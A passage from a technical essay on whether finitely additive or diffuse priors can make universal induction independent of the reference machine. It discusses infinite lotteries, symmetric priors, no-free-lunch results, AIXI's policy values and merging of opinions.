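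The philosopher John Norton gives a similar proof for de Finetti's lottery in *Infinite Lottery Machines*. He starts with a fair roulette wheel, where rearranging the numbers on the 38 pockets wouldn't change anyone's chances. Norton calls this condition label independence, and takes it to be what choosing without favour means. In an infinite lottery, one permutation swaps the odd and even numbers, so label independence would give each set probability 1/2. Another maps the odd numbers onto 1, 5, 9, … and the even numbers onto all the others, so these two sets would also have probability 1/2 each. But the four sequences that start at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and go up in steps of four would be equally likely under label independence, so 1, 5, 9, … would have probability 1/4. Norton's permutations are all computable, so his proof also applies to programs.

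Leaving some sets without a probability, as natural density does, is not enough to avoid a contradiction. Pruss (2020), in *Label independence and lotteries*, notes that a contradiction follows if even one infinite set with an infinite complement has a probability. If one such set has probability p, then by label independence they all do. R_0, R_1 and their union are all sets of this kind, so p = 2p and p is 0. But R_0, R_1 and R_2 together have probability 3p, which must be 1.

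One prior stays the same under every relabelling. It gives probability 0 to finite sets and probability 1 to sets that leave out only finitely many numbers, and it leaves the probability of every other set undefined. This prior treats all machines alike, but it is useless for prediction. After any data, infinitely many programs print a 1 next and infinitely many do not, so the probability of a 1 is undefined.

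### Giving up additivity or relabelling

Norton keeps label independence and abandons finite additivity. In his view, imposing a finitely additive probability on the lottery changes the problem, because the probability must favour some numberings over others. Norton and Parker (2021), in *An Infinite Lottery Paradox*, show a drawback of this position using the multiples of 4. Every multiple of 4 is even, and infinitely many even numbers are not multiples of 4, so an even number should be more likely to win than a multiple of 4. But a permutation maps the even numbers onto the multiples of 4, so label independence implies that the two sets are equally likely to contain the winning number.

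On Norton's account, all infinite sets with infinite complements have the same intermediate chance, so he accepts that the even numbers are as likely as the multiples of 4. Matthew Parker replies that this is a poor guide to betting, because it would be irrational to be indifferent between two bets that cost the same if one wins whenever the other does and in infinitely many further cases. He therefore drops the assumption that any two sets can be compared. On his account, the even numbers are more likely than the multiples of 4, but they can't be compared with the odd numbers, even as equally likely.

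Neither account would help universal induction. After any data, the programs that continue with a 1 and those that continue with a 0 form disjoint infinite sets. Norton's logic gives the two sets equal chances, and Parker's leaves them incomparable. Parker (2020), in *Comparative infinite lottery logic*, makes the related complaint that Norton's logic is useless for testing cosmological theories that posit infinitely many universes. Norton responds by giving up hope of such tests.

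Bartha instead keeps finite additivity and restricts the relabellings. He allows shifts, which add a fixed number to every label, and permutations of finitely many labels. His test is whether the permitted relabellings can fit several separate copies of a set into fewer copies of it. Unrestricted relabelling fails because it can carry the odd numbers onto 1, 5, 9, … and also onto 3, 7, 11, …, so two copies of the odd numbers fit inside one. Shifts and finite permutations pass. Bartha compares the lottery to a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Squeezing the lower half of the interval into the lowest quarter does not preserve that distribution, because it depends on the distances between points. An even spread over a countable set similarly depends on how the set is ordered.

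This is a reasonable answer for lottery tickets, which have numbers printed on them. But the order of programs depends on the machine and on our convention for listing them. Bartha's restriction explains why a diffuse prior can be unaffected by the difference between U and V, which is a single exchange. It doesn't cover a change of machine that moves infinitely many programs, the case where neutrality was still missing.

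### One program at almost every position

Someone could object that prediction depends on what programs print, and many programs print the same thing. An even spread over programs might therefore give each hypothesis the same probability on every machine, even though relabelling changes the probabilities of other sets of programs.

Natural density fails this weaker test too. Given a standard list of programs p_1, p_2, p_3, … and any program f, a new list can have p_1 at position 1, p_2 at position 4, p_3 at position 9, and so on through the perfect squares, with f at all the remaining positions. The new list contains every program, but only 1,000 of its first million positions are squares, so f occupies at least 999,000 of those million positions. The share of squares among the first N positions is about 1/√N, which goes to 0 as N grows, so f has density 1.

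If f prints only 1s, a person who spreads belief evenly over this list is certain of hypothesis A. If f is a program for B, which changes to 0s after a thousand steps, the person is certain of B. After a thousand 1s, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is therefore 1 with the first list and 0 with the second. This disagreement is worse than the one between the universal priors of U and V, since each of those priors still gives about one chance in a million to the hypothesis that the other makes most probable.

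The new list meets the usual standard for a numbering of programs. A numbering is acceptable if one program can translate it into a standard numbering and another can translate back. Here, p_n in the standard list translates to position n² in the new one. In the other direction, we check whether the position is a square. If it is, its square root is the program's number in the standard list. If it isn't, the program is f.

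In 1958 the logician Hartley Rogers proved that any two acceptable numberings differ only by a computable permutation. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, uses this theorem to move weights from one list of hypotheses to another. A list that repeats f almost everywhere can still be a rearrangement of a normal one, because a normal list already contains infinitely many programs that behave exactly like f. We can produce such programs by adding idle instructions, which don't change what a program does. The permutation matches these programs with the repeated entries. The new list contains the same hypotheses as the old one, each infinitely often, in a different order.

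Other finitely additive spreads do no better than density. The following proof is assembled here from standard facts. Suppose P assigns a probability to every set of positions and gives each hypothesis the same probability in every acceptable list.

1. Choose a whole number k of at least 2 and sort the positions by their remainder on division by k. The probabilities of the k classes add up to 1, so at least one class has a probability of 1/k or less.
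2. Put the standard programs p_1, p_2, p_3, … in that class and f at every other position. This list is acceptable for the same reason as the list with squares. In it, what f computes has a probability of at least 1 − 1/k.
3. By assumption, that probability is the same in every acceptable list. Since k can be as large as we like, the probability must be 1.
4. The same argument applies to any program g. But if f and g compute different things, they cannot both have probability 1.

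This proof also works when P isn't diffuse. No fixed rule for weighting positions, even or uneven, keeps each hypothesis's probability the same across all acceptable lists.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes, whom Norton quotes, held that an infinite set has no place in probability theory until we specify the limiting process that generates it from finite sets. He wrote that the probability that an integer is even can have any value between 0 and 1, depending on the process. Norton objects that scientists sometimes face infinite sets without a preferred order. In the theory of eternal inflation, for example, cosmologists have no agreed way to order infinitely many "pocket universes", so they can't say what fraction of them has a given property. For programs, Jaynes's advice amounts to choosing an order in which to list them. A defender of an even spread would then have to say why one order is better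 than another, which is the original problem of saying why one machine is better than another.

### An even spread over inputs

The most natural limiting process for programs is to give each of the 2^n strings of n bits the same probability, feed them to a monotone machine U, and let n grow.

Choosing one of these inputs at random is the same as flipping a fair coin n times, so we get the sum that defines M_U(x), limited to programs that fit into n bits:

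share of n-bit inputs that produce x = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over minimal programs p for x with |p| ≤ n.

As n grows, the sum includes longer programs and rises to M_U(x), so the even spread gives the universal prior of U again.

For n = 30, for example, 2^20 inputs begin with the ten 0s that make U print A, while exactly one input is the 30-bit program for B. Every input has the same probability, but the odds are again 1,048,576 to one in favour of A, because a short program is the start of more inputs than a long one. On V, the same odds favour B.

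The limit also defines a finitely additive prior over all finite inputs. Each input drops out of the spread once n exceeds its length, so its probability in the limit is 0, although all inputs together have probability 1. This prior is diffuse and as even as one could ask for, yet its probability for data beginning with x is exactly M_U(x). We get the same limit by listing all strings in order of length and measuring, at the end of each length, the share of strings so far that produce data beginning with x.

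*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* gives a smaller example of how an even spread of probability depends on the code. A box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Suppose the first digit of the code separates fruit from vegetables and a second digit separates the two fruits. Treating the two values of each digit as equally likely then gives the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If each object instead has its own letter, and the letters are equally likely, each object has probability 1/3. Sunehag and Hutter narrow the choice of code by requiring a universal machine, but this doesn't determine which universal machine to use.

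Their derivation also shows where finite additivity could enter. They consider an agent that accepts or rejects bets on which program generates the data. If the payoffs of each bet shrink to zero along the list of programs, their rationality axioms imply that every program has a weight and that the weights have a finite sum. If the payoffs only have to be bounded, the axioms lead to a finitely additive probability, and countable additivity requires a further assumption. Neither version requires the agent to treat programs equally, which takes the separate principle of indifference.

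### Replacing the even spread

Solomonoff himself justified his prior by indifference. He argued that we have no reason to prefer one input sequence of a given length to another. But a biased coin yields the same class of priors as a fair one, and Sterkenburg proves that this holds for every computable source of random bits that gives each single infinite sequence probability zero. (The only machines excluded are those that give some hypothesis a code the new source never generates.)

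Suppose we feed U flips of a coin that lands on 0 nine times in ten. The ten 0s that start A now have probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The program for B has one 1 and twenty-nine 0s, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.9^29, or about 0.005. The odds of A against B drop from over a million to one to about 74 to one. By Sterkenburg's theorem, some other universal machine gives exactly this prior when fed fair flips.

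A machine can compensate for a change in its random source by converting one kind of randomness into another. A simple routine reads the biased flips in pairs, turns 01 into 0 and 10 into 1, and ignores 00 and 11. Since 01 and 10 are equally likely, the output is fair bits that U can run on. Sterkenburg's proof requires more than this, because the converted machine must itself be universal.

The theorem undermines indifference as a justification for the universal prior. If we start with U and fair coin flips, biasing the flips toward 0 changes the prior in the same way as keeping them fair and switching to a suitable machine. The assumption that all inputs are equally likely therefore implies nothing about the probabilities of the hypotheses until we fix a machine.

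Sterkenburg also removes one argument for using weights of 2^(−K(ν)). Hutter had argued that they are the best choice because they are at least a constant fraction of any other weights that a program can approximate from below. But every universal mixture can be written with weights that have this property. The list of semimeasures includes one, κ, that is itself a mixture with Hutter's weights. Distributing the positive weight that a universal mixture gives κ among the components of κ leaves the probability of every string unchanged, and the resulting weights have the property Hutter cited.

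### A prior over the sequences themselves

We can avoid programs altogether by putting a prior on the computable sequences. The set of computable sequences is the same for every universal machine, so changing the machine doesn't change such a prior. On its own this is a weak kind of neutrality, since we could give each sequence the weight it has under V and never mention V. We also need to justify the prior without referring to a machine.

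We can use symmetry to choose a prior. Suppose we require the prior to give a set of sequences the same probability before and after we flip any fixed, finite collection of bits, such as the third and the tenth, in every sequence. Such a flip turns each computable sequence into another computable sequence. We can build a finitely additive prior with this symmetry.

1. For each n, take the 2^n sequences that consist of any n bits followed by 0s for ever. All of them are computable. Give each one probability 2^(−n).
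2. For any set of computable sequences, record its probability at each n, and take the limit as n grows. Some of these probabilities never settle down, but mathematicians have generalised limits that assign a value in such cases and still respect finite addition.
3. Flipping bits among the first m positions only reorders the 2^n sequences once n is at least m. The flips therefore leave every limit unchanged.

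Each sequence has probability at most 2^(−n) at stage n, so its final probability is 0. The result is a diffuse prior over the computable sequences.

The flips form an abelian group, so the order in which we carry them out doesn't matter. The construction is therefore an instance of the general theorem that every abelian group is amenable, which means that the group has a finitely additive probability that its operations leave unchanged. The computable relabellings of the numbers also form a group, but the argument with remainders shows that this group is not amenable.

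So a machine-neutral prior does exist, and it rests on a simple symmetry. Unfortunately it never learns. For any two strings of k bits, some flip carries the sequences that begin with one onto the sequences that begin with the other, so both strings have the same probability. There are 2^k such strings, and each has probability 2^(−k). After a string x, the probability of a 1 is therefore

P(x1)/P(x) = 2^(−(k+1))/2^(−k) = 1/2.

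After a thousand 1s, U gave nearly all the probability for the next bit to a 1, and V gave nearly all of it to a 0. The symmetric prior gives 1 and 0 probability 1/2 each, and would still do so after a million 1s.

The prior we built also gives probability 1 to the sequence ending in an endless run of 0s, because every sequence in step 1 ends that way. It can still give every next bit probability 1/2 because, for any step we name, it gives probability 1 to the last 1 coming after that step. If we had used endless 1s in step 1, the prior would give probability 1 to an endless run of 1s at the end instead. Symmetric priors can therefore differ on how the infinite sequence ends, but they all give the same probability to any given finite string.

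This requires a prior that is only finitely additive. A countably additive fair-coin prior makes the same predictions, but it gives the computable sequences a total probability of zero, since there are only countably many of them. A countably additive prior that is certain the sequence is computable must give some sequence positive probability, and if the data follow that sequence, the prior's predictions of the next bit converge to the truth. De Finetti's rule allows a prior to be certain that the sequence is computable and still treat strings completely symmetrically, but such a prior does not learn from the data.

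### No free lunch

Suppose someone guesses each bit by a fixed rule, such as "repeat the last bit", "continue the simplest pattern" or "choose the bit that breaks the simplest pattern". Under the symmetric prior, each guess is right with probability 1/2 whatever came before, so every rule has n/2 expected successes in n guesses.

This is a version of the no-free-lunch results in machine learning, which also show that learning methods perform equally well when all possibilities count equally. Sterkenburg treats them as the counterpart of the subjectivist view that no prior suits all circumstances. He adds that the exact theorems depend on how the learning problem and success are defined, and that sufficiently weak standards do allow a free lunch. Convergence on every computable sequence is not an example, because a universal prior achieves it by giving some strings more probability than others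 of the same length, as any predictor that ever departs from 1/2 must, and the symmetry forbids this.

The symmetry also depends on how we write the data as bits. Suppose we re-encode each sequence by changing an opening 00 to 0, an opening 01 to 10, and an opening 1 to 11. This re-encoding is computable and reversible, and it maps the sequences beginning with 0 onto those beginning with 0 or 10. The symmetric prior gives the original set probability 1/2 and the re-encoded set 3/4, so it is not invariant under the re-encoding. An invariant prior would have to give the sequences beginning with 10 probability zero, but symmetry under the flips requires 1/4. The prior is therefore neutral between machines that process the bits, but not between all the ways of encoding the world as bits.

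A prior with a weaker symmetry can still learn from data. The raven example used a uniform prior over the unknown fraction of black ravens, which gives every ordering of the same observations the same probability. For binary data, this prior needs no reference machine and learns the frequency of 1s. But after a thousand bits that alternate between 0 and 1, it still gives a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is a 1, because its predictions depend only on how many 0s and 1s have appeared.

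## Whether finite additivity changes predictions or actions

The symmetric prior over computable sequences gives probability 1 to the sequence being computable, while an ordinary fair coin gives it probability 0, but each finite string has the same probability under both. Someone who only has to predict bits could therefore use either. More generally, when each step has finitely many possible outcomes, every finitely additive prior makes the same predictions as some countably additive one.

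A finitely additive prior can spread probability evenly over n, the step after which a sequence of 1s changes to 0s. Someone with this prior predicts a 1 at every step, as does someone who believes hypothesis A, on which every bit is 1. They disagree about whether a 0 will ever appear. The believer in A is certain that it won't, while the person with the even prior is certain that it will, but later than any step they name.

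### Averaging over hypotheses

Let F be a finitely additive prior over hypotheses. Its predictive distribution P gives each string x the average of ν(x) over the hypotheses ν, weighted by F. To estimate this average, we can sort the hypotheses into a hundred equal bands by the value of ν(x), multiply the bottom value of each band by the band's probability under F, and add up the results. The estimate is within 0.01 of the average, and narrower bands make it as accurate as we like. Each estimate is a finite sum, so we don't need countable additivity.

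If every hypothesis satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) = ν(x), then P(x0) + P(x1) = P(x) too. Semimeasures need one adjustment because their output may stop. We add a third symbol that means "the output has ended" and repeats for ever once it appears. This fits *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015), which describes a semimeasure as a probability measure over finite and infinite strings together. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) uses an end symbol in a similar way for language models, some of which have a positive probability of never finishing a string.

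### A countably additive counterpart

An event is a finite-data event if some fixed number of symbols is enough to settle whether it occurs. "The third bit is 1" is an example, but "a 0 appears eventually" is not. The probability P gives a finite-data event is a sum over finitely many strings, and these probabilities are finitely additive.

The probabilities that a finitely additive prior assigns to finite-data events could violate countable additivity only if infinitely many disjoint, non-empty finite-data events together made up a single finite-data event. This can't happen when there are finitely many symbols.

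1. Suppose there were such events. No finite number of them would cover E, because each of the others contains at least one more sequence.
2. For some first symbol b_1, no finite number of the events covers the part of E that begins with b_1. Otherwise we could combine the finite covers for each possible first symbol into a finite cover of E. In the same way we can choose b_2, b_3 and so on, so that no finite number of the events covers the part of E that begins with b_1 … b_j, for any j.
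3. The first m symbols settle E, for some m. Some sequence in E begins with b_1 … b_m, so every sequence with this beginning is in E, including the infinite sequence b_1 b_2 b_3 …
4. This sequence must therefore belong to one of the events, say E_k. Some number j of symbols settles E_k, so E_k contains every sequence that begins with b_1 … b_j. Then E_k alone covers a part of E that no finite number of events was supposed to cover.

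The property behind this proof, called compactness, makes P countably additive on finite-data events even if F is not countably additive on hypotheses. Carathéodory's extension theorem, which Du and colleagues also use, then extends P uniquely to a countably additive probability on all events generated by countable combinations of finite-data events. *Construction of local structure maps for cellular automata* (2013) states the combined result for sequences of symbols. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni also use it in *Merging and Testing Opinions* (2014), and call the countable additivity of P on finite-data events "easy to see".

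The extended probability is the countably additive counterpart of F. After data x with positive probability, both assign probability P(x1)/P(x) to the next bit being 1, so their predictions from finite data always receive the same score. Anyone who wants a diffuse prior for its predictions can therefore get the same predictions without giving up countable additivity.

But the counterpart may require different hypotheses, because it is a probability over all sequences and may give the computable ones a total probability of zero, as the fair coin does. The two can also disagree about the infinite future. Some events, such as "a 0 appears eventually", are certain to be confirmed by finite data if they are true. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) show in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* that if a finitely additive probability and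 a countably additive one disagree on any event that the extension covers, they disagree on at least one event of this kind. In the example of the late change, the even spread gives "a 0 appears eventually" probability 1 and its counterpart gives it probability 0.

### Any predictor from a diffuse prior

Requiring a diffuse prior does not narrow the choice of predictor, because every predictor comes from some diffuse prior. Let P be any predictive distribution for bits, so that P is 1 on the empty string and P(x0) + P(x1) = P(x) for every x. A small change to the construction of the symmetric prior gives a diffuse prior over the computable sequences whose predictions are exactly P. The proof is assembled here from standard facts.

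1. For each n, take every string x of n bits and continue it with a block of n 0s and a single 1, repeated for ever. The resulting 2^n sequences are all computable. Give the sequence that begins with x the probability P(x).
2. For any set of computable sequences, take the limit of its probability as n grows, using a generalised limit if the probability never settles down.
3. Let y be a string of m bits. At every stage from m on, the sequences that begin with y have a total probability of P(y), because P(y) is the sum of P(x) over all the n-bit strings x that begin with y. The limit is therefore also P(y).
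4. The pattern at stage n repeats every n + 1 bits and no sooner, so no sequence appears at two stages. Each sequence therefore has probability 0 in the limit.

P can be the universal prior of any reference machine, once Solomonoff's normalisation has rescaled the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they sum to one. One diffuse prior can therefore give the same predictions as U and another the same predictions as V, so the two disagree after a thousand 1s just as U and V do. Both still assign probability zero to every individual sequence and probability one to the sequence being computable.

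We can turn these into priors over programs by choosing one program on U for each computable sequence. So even someone who takes U's programs as hypotheses and gives each probability zero may end up with V's predictions.

In a related result, Pomatto and colleagues prove that for any countably additive probability P over sequences, there are at least as many merely finitely additive probabilities that agree with P on every finite string as there are real numbers. They choose a set D that contains a continuation of every finite string, and for each finite-data event E, they give "E happens and the sequence is in D" the probability P(E). This assignment extends to a full prior because a finitely additive probability can always be extended to more events.

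This recipe works only for finite-data events. Khan and colleagues found that a proof Nielsen published in 2021 had applied it to events that finite data can confirm but not always refute. To see how this fails, let D be a countable set that contains a continuation of every string, and let P be the fair coin. We can choose an opening segment of each member of D, long enough that the event G, that the sequence begins with one of these segments, has probability below 1/2. G is an event of the kind Nielsen used, and it contains D, so "G happens and the sequence is in D" is the same event as "the sequence is in D". But the recipe gives the first description a probability below 1/2 and the second a probability of 1.

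If the hypotheses are the computable sequences, dropping countable additivity widens the choice of predictor. A finitely additive prior over them can make any predictions, including those of a fair coin forever, which no countably additive prior over them can make. If uncomputable sequences are also allowed as hypotheses, finite and countable additivity permit the same predictors. In both cases, finite additivity permits every predictor that countable additivity does, so it can't settle the choice between U and V.

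### When the diffuse part drops out

Data do not always make the diffuse part of a prior irrelevant. Any finitely additive prior F over a countable list of hypotheses splits into a countably additive part and a diffuse part. The countably additive part gives each set the sum of the probabilities that F gives its members. The diffuse part is the remainder. It gives every finite set zero, and it is never negative, because F gives a set at least as much probability as any of its finite subsets. If we observe a whole number to which the diffuse part gave probability zero, Bayes' rule removes that part and only the countably additive part matters.

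This is correct when the data identify the hypothesis. In Dubins's example, learning the program's name reduces the probability of the even spread to zero, whichever program it is.

But the data in universal induction are a program's output, not its name, and infinitely many programs produce any given output. The diffuse part gives each of these programs probability zero but can give the whole set positive probability. Partial information about a whole number can have the same effect, since learning that the number is even leaves infinitely many candidates.

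For example, suppose we give hypothesis A a probability of 1/2 and spread the other half over the computable sequences according to the symmetric prior. After n 1s, the data have probability 1 under A and 2^(−n) under the symmetric part, so the odds are 2^n to one in favour of A, or 1,024 to one after ten 1s. The symmetric part loses weight gradually, just as the hypothesis of a fair coin would. If the next bit is 0, A is ruled out and the symmetric part has all the probability.

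In an example by Pomatto and colleagues, the diffuse part never loses any weight. One hypothesis is a random process that is certain to produce infinitely many 1s. Each of the others follows the same process for n steps, with a different n for each, and then produces only 0s. The prior gives the first hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the values of n. After t bits, the hypotheses with n less than t have a combined prior probability of zero, and all the others give the data the same probability as the first, so the weight of the diffuse part stays at 1/2.

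The priors over programs that reproduce M_U are entirely diffuse, and they predict as well as M_U does. So we can't ignore the diffuse part of a prior over programs without checking how it spreads probability over the programs' outputs.

### What AIXI's values depend on

An agent's prior affects its actions as well as its predictions. For AIXI, two priors that give the same predictions also give the same optimal actions if, as Leike and Hutter assume, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factors have a finite sum, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

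Under AIXI's definition with a finitely additive prior F over environments, we work out a policy's expected discounted reward in each environment and then average over the environments. We get the same answer if we average the percept probabilities first and then work out the policy's value from the resulting predictive distribution.

1. Fix a policy and consider only the first k steps. There are finitely many possible percept strings of length k, so the expected reward in an environment is a finite sum of rewards multiplied by percept probabilities.
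2. Averages under F respect finite sums. Averaging the expected rewards therefore gives the same result as using the averaged percept probabilities.
3. The steps after k add at most γ_(k+1) + γ_(k+2) + … to either answer, whatever the environment. The two answers therefore differ by at most this amount.
4. The discount factors have a finite sum, so this amount goes to 0 as k grows, and the two answers must be equal.

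The same reasoning applies after any history with positive probability, because the values depend on ratios of predictive probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, everything after the first hundred steps accounts for less than 0.003 per cent of the total possible value. A policy therefore has nearly the same value at the start under two priors that agree about percepts for a hundred steps.

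An agent with prior F thus ranks policies exactly as if it were certain of a single environment, whose percept probabilities are the averages under F. That environment may be uncomputable, but it is countably additive.

De Finetti's rule still permits the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI sticks to a policy because it expects punishment for deviating. Requiring the prior to be diffuse would not exclude these effects either. To see this, let ξ be the predictive distribution of the dogmatic prior, after rescaling the prior's total weight to 1 and treating an environment that ends as giving reward 0 forever.

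At stage n, the environment takes its first n percepts from a finite table that lists a percept for every possible string of actions. We fill in the table at random, drawing each percept with the probability that ξ gives it after the actions and percepts that lead up to it. The probability that a given string of actions produces a given string of percepts then equals the probability that ξ assigns to those percepts given those actions. After step n, the percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions and repeat a pattern that marks the stage, as in the construction for sequences. The limit as n grows is a diffuse prior over computable environments that gives the same percept probabilities as ξ.

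An agent with this prior gives each environment probability zero but behaves just as AIXI does under the dogmatic prior. The same construction reproduces AIXI's behaviour for every other reference machine.

### Treating all actions alike

We could try to exclude dogmatic priors by symmetry. A dogmatic prior treats the action that its policy recommends differently from the others, so we might require the prior to stay the same when we relabel the actions at any finite number of steps. A prior with this symmetry exists, but it makes every policy equally good.

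Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let ν be any computable environment in which the action matters at every step. For each finite string of bits s, called a mask, let ν_s be the environment that swaps the two actions at every step where s has a 1 and otherwise behaves like ν. At stage n, give each of the 2^n masks of n bits the same probability, and again take a limit as n grows. When n is at least m, relabelling actions during the first m steps only reorders the masks, so it leaves the limit unchanged. Each environment has probability 0 in the limit.

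For any horizon m and any string of m actions, the masks at stage m or later turn that string into every possible string of m actions equally often. The average probability of a given string of percepts is therefore the same whichever actions the agent takes. So all policies have the same expected reward up to every horizon and, by the bound on later rewards, the same total value.

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior uses the same cancellation, but they must fix the agent's lifetime before choosing the machine. Here one prior works for every lifetime, including an infinite one. No universal mixture could do this. Suppose a mixture gives weight w to the environment whose observations copy the agent's actions. If the agent's actions are some string of t bits, the mixture gives the same string of observations a probability of at least w. If the mixture's predictions didn't depend on the actions,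 it would have to give each of the 2^t strings of observations a probability of at least w, whatever the agent did. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so t is at most log₂(1/w). With w = 2^(−20), for example, the mixture's predictions can be independent of the agent's actions for at most twenty steps.

Finite additivity therefore makes this unlimited indifference possible with computable environments, which is new but hardly an improvement. Suppose ν gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. Under the symmetric prior, each action has an expected reward of 1/2 at the first step, and still does after a thousand steps in which action 1 was always rewarded and action 0 never was. The prior over sequences that treats all strings alike fails to learn for the same reason. The agent's behavior depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule, so we now have to choose that rule instead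 of a machine.

### Where the equivalence fails

The symmetric prior over actions does give the agent a reason to prefer one policy if it cares only about its long-run average reward. Every mask is finite, so in every environment under the prior there is a step after which action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Always taking action 1 therefore earns a long-run average of 1 in every environment, and always taking action 0 earns 0. In the countably additive counterpart, each reward is like the flip of a fair coin whatever the agent does, so both policies earn an average of 1/2 with probability 1. The two priors thus give the same predictions at every step but different rankings of the policies by long-run average reward.

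This depends on how we define the agent's goal. Under either prior, both policies have an expected average reward of 1/2 over the first n steps, for every n, so an agent that takes the limit of these expectations would still be indifferent between them. An agent that does prefer action 1 does so because of our choice of ν. If we had started from an environment that rewards action 0, we would have obtained another symmetric prior that gives the same predictions but favors action 0.

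Unbounded rewards can also separate a prior from its counterpart, even with discounting. One component of a prior that Khan and colleagues construct is certain that the sequence contains exactly one 1, but gives probability zero to its being at any particular position. The countably additive counterpart of this component is certain that every bit is 0. We can turn this into a decision. Let the discount factor at step t be 2^(−t), and suppose the agent must choose between two options at the start:

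- a reward of 1 at the first step, which is worth 1/2 after discounting;
- a ticket that pays 2^n at step n, where n is the position of the single 1.

If we know n, the ticket is worth 2^n × 2^(−n) = 1. This is true for every n, so the ticket's average value over the environments is also 1, and an agent that follows AIXI's definition takes it. But the probability that the ticket pays by any given step is 0, so an agent that uses the counterpart assigns the ticket a value of 0 and takes the sure reward. If rewards were at most 1, a late payment would be worth almost nothing and this disagreement could not arise.

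The last assumption is that each percept comes from a finite set. If the first percept can be any whole number and the prior spreads belief evenly over them, each number has probability 0 although some number is certain to appear. No countably additive probability gives these predictions, even for a single step. The compactness proof then fails at its second step, because combining finite covers for infinitely many first symbols need not give a finite cover.

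The extension proof in *The Statistical Compass* (2026) allows infinite percept sets, but it relies on a condition called tightness. For whole numbers, this means that for any probability below 1, some finite set of numbers has at least that probability. An even spread over the whole numbers is not tight, because every finite set has probability 0.

How a number arrives can therefore matter. In the two-trade money pump that Seidenfeld and Schervish describe, the machine announces n all at once. Suppose it instead outputs n 1s followed by a 0, one symbol per step. Each step then has only two possible percepts, and the prior has a countably additive counterpart, which gives probability 1/4 to a message that never ends. That possibility plays the same role as the extra states in Stinchcombe's repair.

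Bayes' rule also doesn't determine what the agent should believe after a number with probability 0 is announced all at once. For infinite sets of outcomes, Pomatto and colleagues therefore take conditional probabilities as given. They require the probabilities after each history to be finitely additive, to give that history probability 1, and to agree with one another when a history gets longer. These conditions hold exactly when finitely many conditional bets can't guarantee a loss. After seeing a 7, the agent can still adopt any coherent opinion about the rest of the sequence, so two agents with the same prior may see the same number and act differently.

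## Whether beliefs still converge without countable additivity

Defenders of universal induction rely on data to bring different predictors into agreement, and mathematicians usually assume countable additivity when they prove that this happens. Convergence here can mean three things. A predictor's probabilities for the next bit can approach the true ones. Two people's probabilities can merge, meaning that they approach each other for all events at once, including events in the infinite future. And a person's belief can settle on the true hypothesis.

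A finitely additive prior can predict the next bit well without converging to the truth or to agreement with others. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to hypothesis A, that every bit is 1, and spreads the other half evenly over the possible steps after which the 1s change to 0s. If A is true, this person assigns probability 1 to each correct bit before seeing it. But the even spread also gives any finite run of 1s probability 1, so the probability of A stays at 1/2 however many 1s appear. This person therefore never comes to agree with someone who is certain of A.

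### Predictions of the next bit

Solomonoff's error bound for the first n predictions involves only strings of up to n bits, so its proof adds finitely many probabilities. The bound therefore holds with or without countable additivity for any prior that dominates the source. Because the total error is bounded, the expected error at step n goes to 0 as n grows, and so does the probability of an error above any fixed size. This is called convergence in probability.

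Textbooks usually state a stronger conclusion, almost sure convergence: with probability 1, the errors shrink to 0 along the infinite sequence. This does not follow from the bound if the source's own probabilities are only finitely additive. For example, suppose a number i is drawn in de Finetti's lottery, and a predictor makes no error before step i and an error of 1 at every step from then on. The expected total error over the first n steps is 0 for every n, but the predictor is certain to err at every step from some point on.

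Nielsen, in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, gives an example of the reverse, where the error is 1 before step i and 0 from then on. The error is certain to reach 0 eventually, but at any given step it is still 1 with probability 1. Countable additivity rules this out, because under it almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability.

These examples do not affect universal induction's usual guarantee, which assumes a computable source with ordinary, countably additive probabilities. The almost sure version of the guarantee depends on the countable additivity of the source, not of the prior. A finitely additive prior that makes the same predictions has the same guarantee.

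Two forecasters can also come to agree on the next bit without any assumption about the source. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, proves this by having one bettor bet against each forecaster, at odds that the forecaster considers fair. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 1 probability 0.5 and the other always gives it 0.9. Vovk's strategy multiplies the bettors' money as follows:

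| Next bit | Bettor against 0.5 | Bettor against 0.9 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 5/6 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Each bet is fair according to the forecaster it is made against, since 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1. Whatever the bits are, the product of the two bettors' fortunes grows by a quarter at every step. After a hundred bits it is about 4.9 billion, so at least one bettor has multiplied their money by 70,000 or more. Vovk proves that if the total disagreement is infinite, at least one bettor gets infinitely rich, provided the second forecaster never rules out an outcome that the first allows. So under that condition, if neither bettor gets infinitely rich, the forecasters' predictions must converge. The calculation never adds up infinitely many probabilities.

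### Agreement about all events

Vovk traces the idea that forecasters who see the same data come to agree to de Finetti, who in 1937 considered two people who both regard the order of past observations as irrelevant. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general theorem in 1962. Let P and Q be countably additive probabilities over infinite sequences, and suppose every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between P(E | x) and Q(E | x) over all events E goes to 0 as the data x grow.

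The condition on Q is called absolute continuity, and we say for short that Q is compatible with P. Sterkenburg uses the theorem to show that a mixture over computable measures learns to predict each of them. If a measure μ has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives every event at least w times the probability μ does, so μ is compatible with the mixture. The theorem covers more than next-bit predictions, but unlike Solomonoff's bound, it doesn't limit the total error.

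Under countable additivity, the probability that a 0 eventually appears is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one appears within n steps. So for large enough n, the probability that these two events differ is as small as we like. Every event that ordinary probability theory covers can be approximated similarly by events that depend only on finite data, so agreement about finite data carries over to all of these events.

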